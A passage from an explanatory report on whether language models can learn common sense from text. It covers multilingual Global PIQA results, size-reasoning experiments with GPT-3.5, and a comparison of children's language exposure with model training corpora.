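| Urhobo (Nigeria) | 66% (55) | 89% (78) |
| Ekpeye (Nigeria) | 33% (11) | 65% (30) |

Fifteen people answered local questions in 12 language varieties and averaged 95.1%, but there was no large human study. The best model scored lower than the one person tested in Tamil (91% versus 95%) and higher than the one tested in Serbian (100% versus 97%). The people had answered earlier versions of the questions, so small differences mean little. Nobody measured human accuracy in the languages where models did worst.

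### Would more text in a language close the gap?

Models do better in languages with more available text. Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, averaged 91.0% on the translated questions in the languages with the most text and 75.0% in those with the least. But these languages also differ in other ways, such as how closely they resemble a major language, and no one varied the amount of text to isolate its effect.

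Shekhawati and Urhobo are both in the lowest category for available data, yet models scored 96% on the translated questions in Shekhawati and 66% in Urhobo. Shekhawati is related to Hindi and uses the same script, so models can probably make up for the shortage of Shekhawati text with what they have learned from Hindi.

The results for Ekpeye and Lingala suggest different remedies. Gemini got all the translated questions right in English, so it had the knowledge they required but didn't know enough Ekpeye. More Ekpeye text on any subject should help. In Lingala, models did well on the translated questions but poorly on questions about local life. More Lingala text would help with those only if it described local life, and text about local life in French or English might help just as much. There were only 100 local questions per language, written by different people, so some of the gap could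 also come from harder questions.

*Global PIQA* points out that people often share cultural knowledge without documenting it on the web. More web text can't supply this undocumented knowledge, so someone has to ask the people who have it. *Global PIQA* did this for its test questions, but it does not allow developers to train models on them.

### What people learn by handling things

Some researchers think that no amount of text can replace seeing and touching things. Gordon and Van Durme mention knowledge that is innate or that children acquire through physical interaction before they can speak. If writers always take such knowledge for granted, a reader who lacks it may have no way to start learning it from text.

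Others answer that text describes objects in so many ways that a model can work out their properties. The results for PaLM and GPT-3 on colors support this view, because both models had learned only from text.

Size is another property that models can learn from text. *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context* (Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2023) tested whether models could tell which of two objects was larger, either with no context or after a sentence describing a situation. Some situations were ordinary, such as a key in a key box. Others went against common sense, such as a computer monitor in a key box, which is possible only if the box is unusually large or the monitor is tiny.

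| | No context | Ordinary situation | Strange situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 76.4% | 85.6% | 41.5% |
| People | 79.1% | 81.4% | 79.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-3.5 judged the usual sizes of things about as well as people did. It scored below chance on strange situations because it often answered according to the usual sizes even when the sentence ruled them out. It did better when the sentence contained "in" or "into" (56.7%) than when only the verb indicated the relative sizes (29.6%). Kondo and colleagues conclude that the model had learned physical common sense but could not reason about the situation. More text about ordinary objects would not obviously fix this, and might even strengthen the model's tendency to answer according to the usual sizes.

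Knowing what an object can be used for is harder than knowing its size or color, since almost anything can serve an unusual purpose. A rolled-up towel makes a passable pillow, for instance, but a rolled-up newspaper does not. In the INTUIT stories, all four OpenAI models did worse relative to people when a story required this kind of inference.

By early 2026, the best models had few problems with written questions of this kind in English. The translated part of *Global PIQA* began as 109 English questions, of which 67 were about the properties of objects and how they interact, and 23 about what people can do with them. The questions drew on earlier tests, including EWoK, which covers basic knowledge of the world. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has never handled an object, correctly answered all 103 questions in the final set in English.

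That score doesn't show whether text is enough, because Gemini also learns from images. The color experiments are better evidence, though they cover a much simpler kind of knowledge. Physical judgment also involves more than answering written questions. In late 2026, leading models still misjudged whether two more books would fit on a shelf in a photo, which most people can see at a glance.

### How much language people need

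People learn common sense from far less language than models do. BabyLM, a competition for training language models on small amounts of text, sets a limit of 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. Large models now train on 15 trillion tokens or more. An English token is about three quarters of a word on average, so the ratio is

$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{100 \times 10^{6}} = 112{,}500$$

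A model with such a corpus has had more than 100,000 times as much language as the child.

Common sense may account for much of this difference. In the experiments described earlier, RoBERTa models trained on 100 million words learned most of the grammar tested but did not do well on the Winograd sentences. A child who has heard that much language has learned both the grammar and the common sense those sentences require.

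Children learn from more than language, so they do not necessarily learn more efficiently from it than models do. A child who hears "careful, it's hot" also sees the steam and may touch the cup. Children can drop things on purpose to see what happens, and adults usually talk to them about what is in front of them. Children may also be born with some expectations about objects and people. Sight alone can't explain how children acquire common sense, because people born blind acquire it too. They still touch things, move around and talk with others.

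The ratio also exaggerates how much text a model needs for common sense. Much of a 15-trillion-token corpus covers subjects such as law and programming, or is in languages the child doesn't speak. A fairer comparison would give a model the child's 100 million words along with everything the child saw, touched and did while hearing them.
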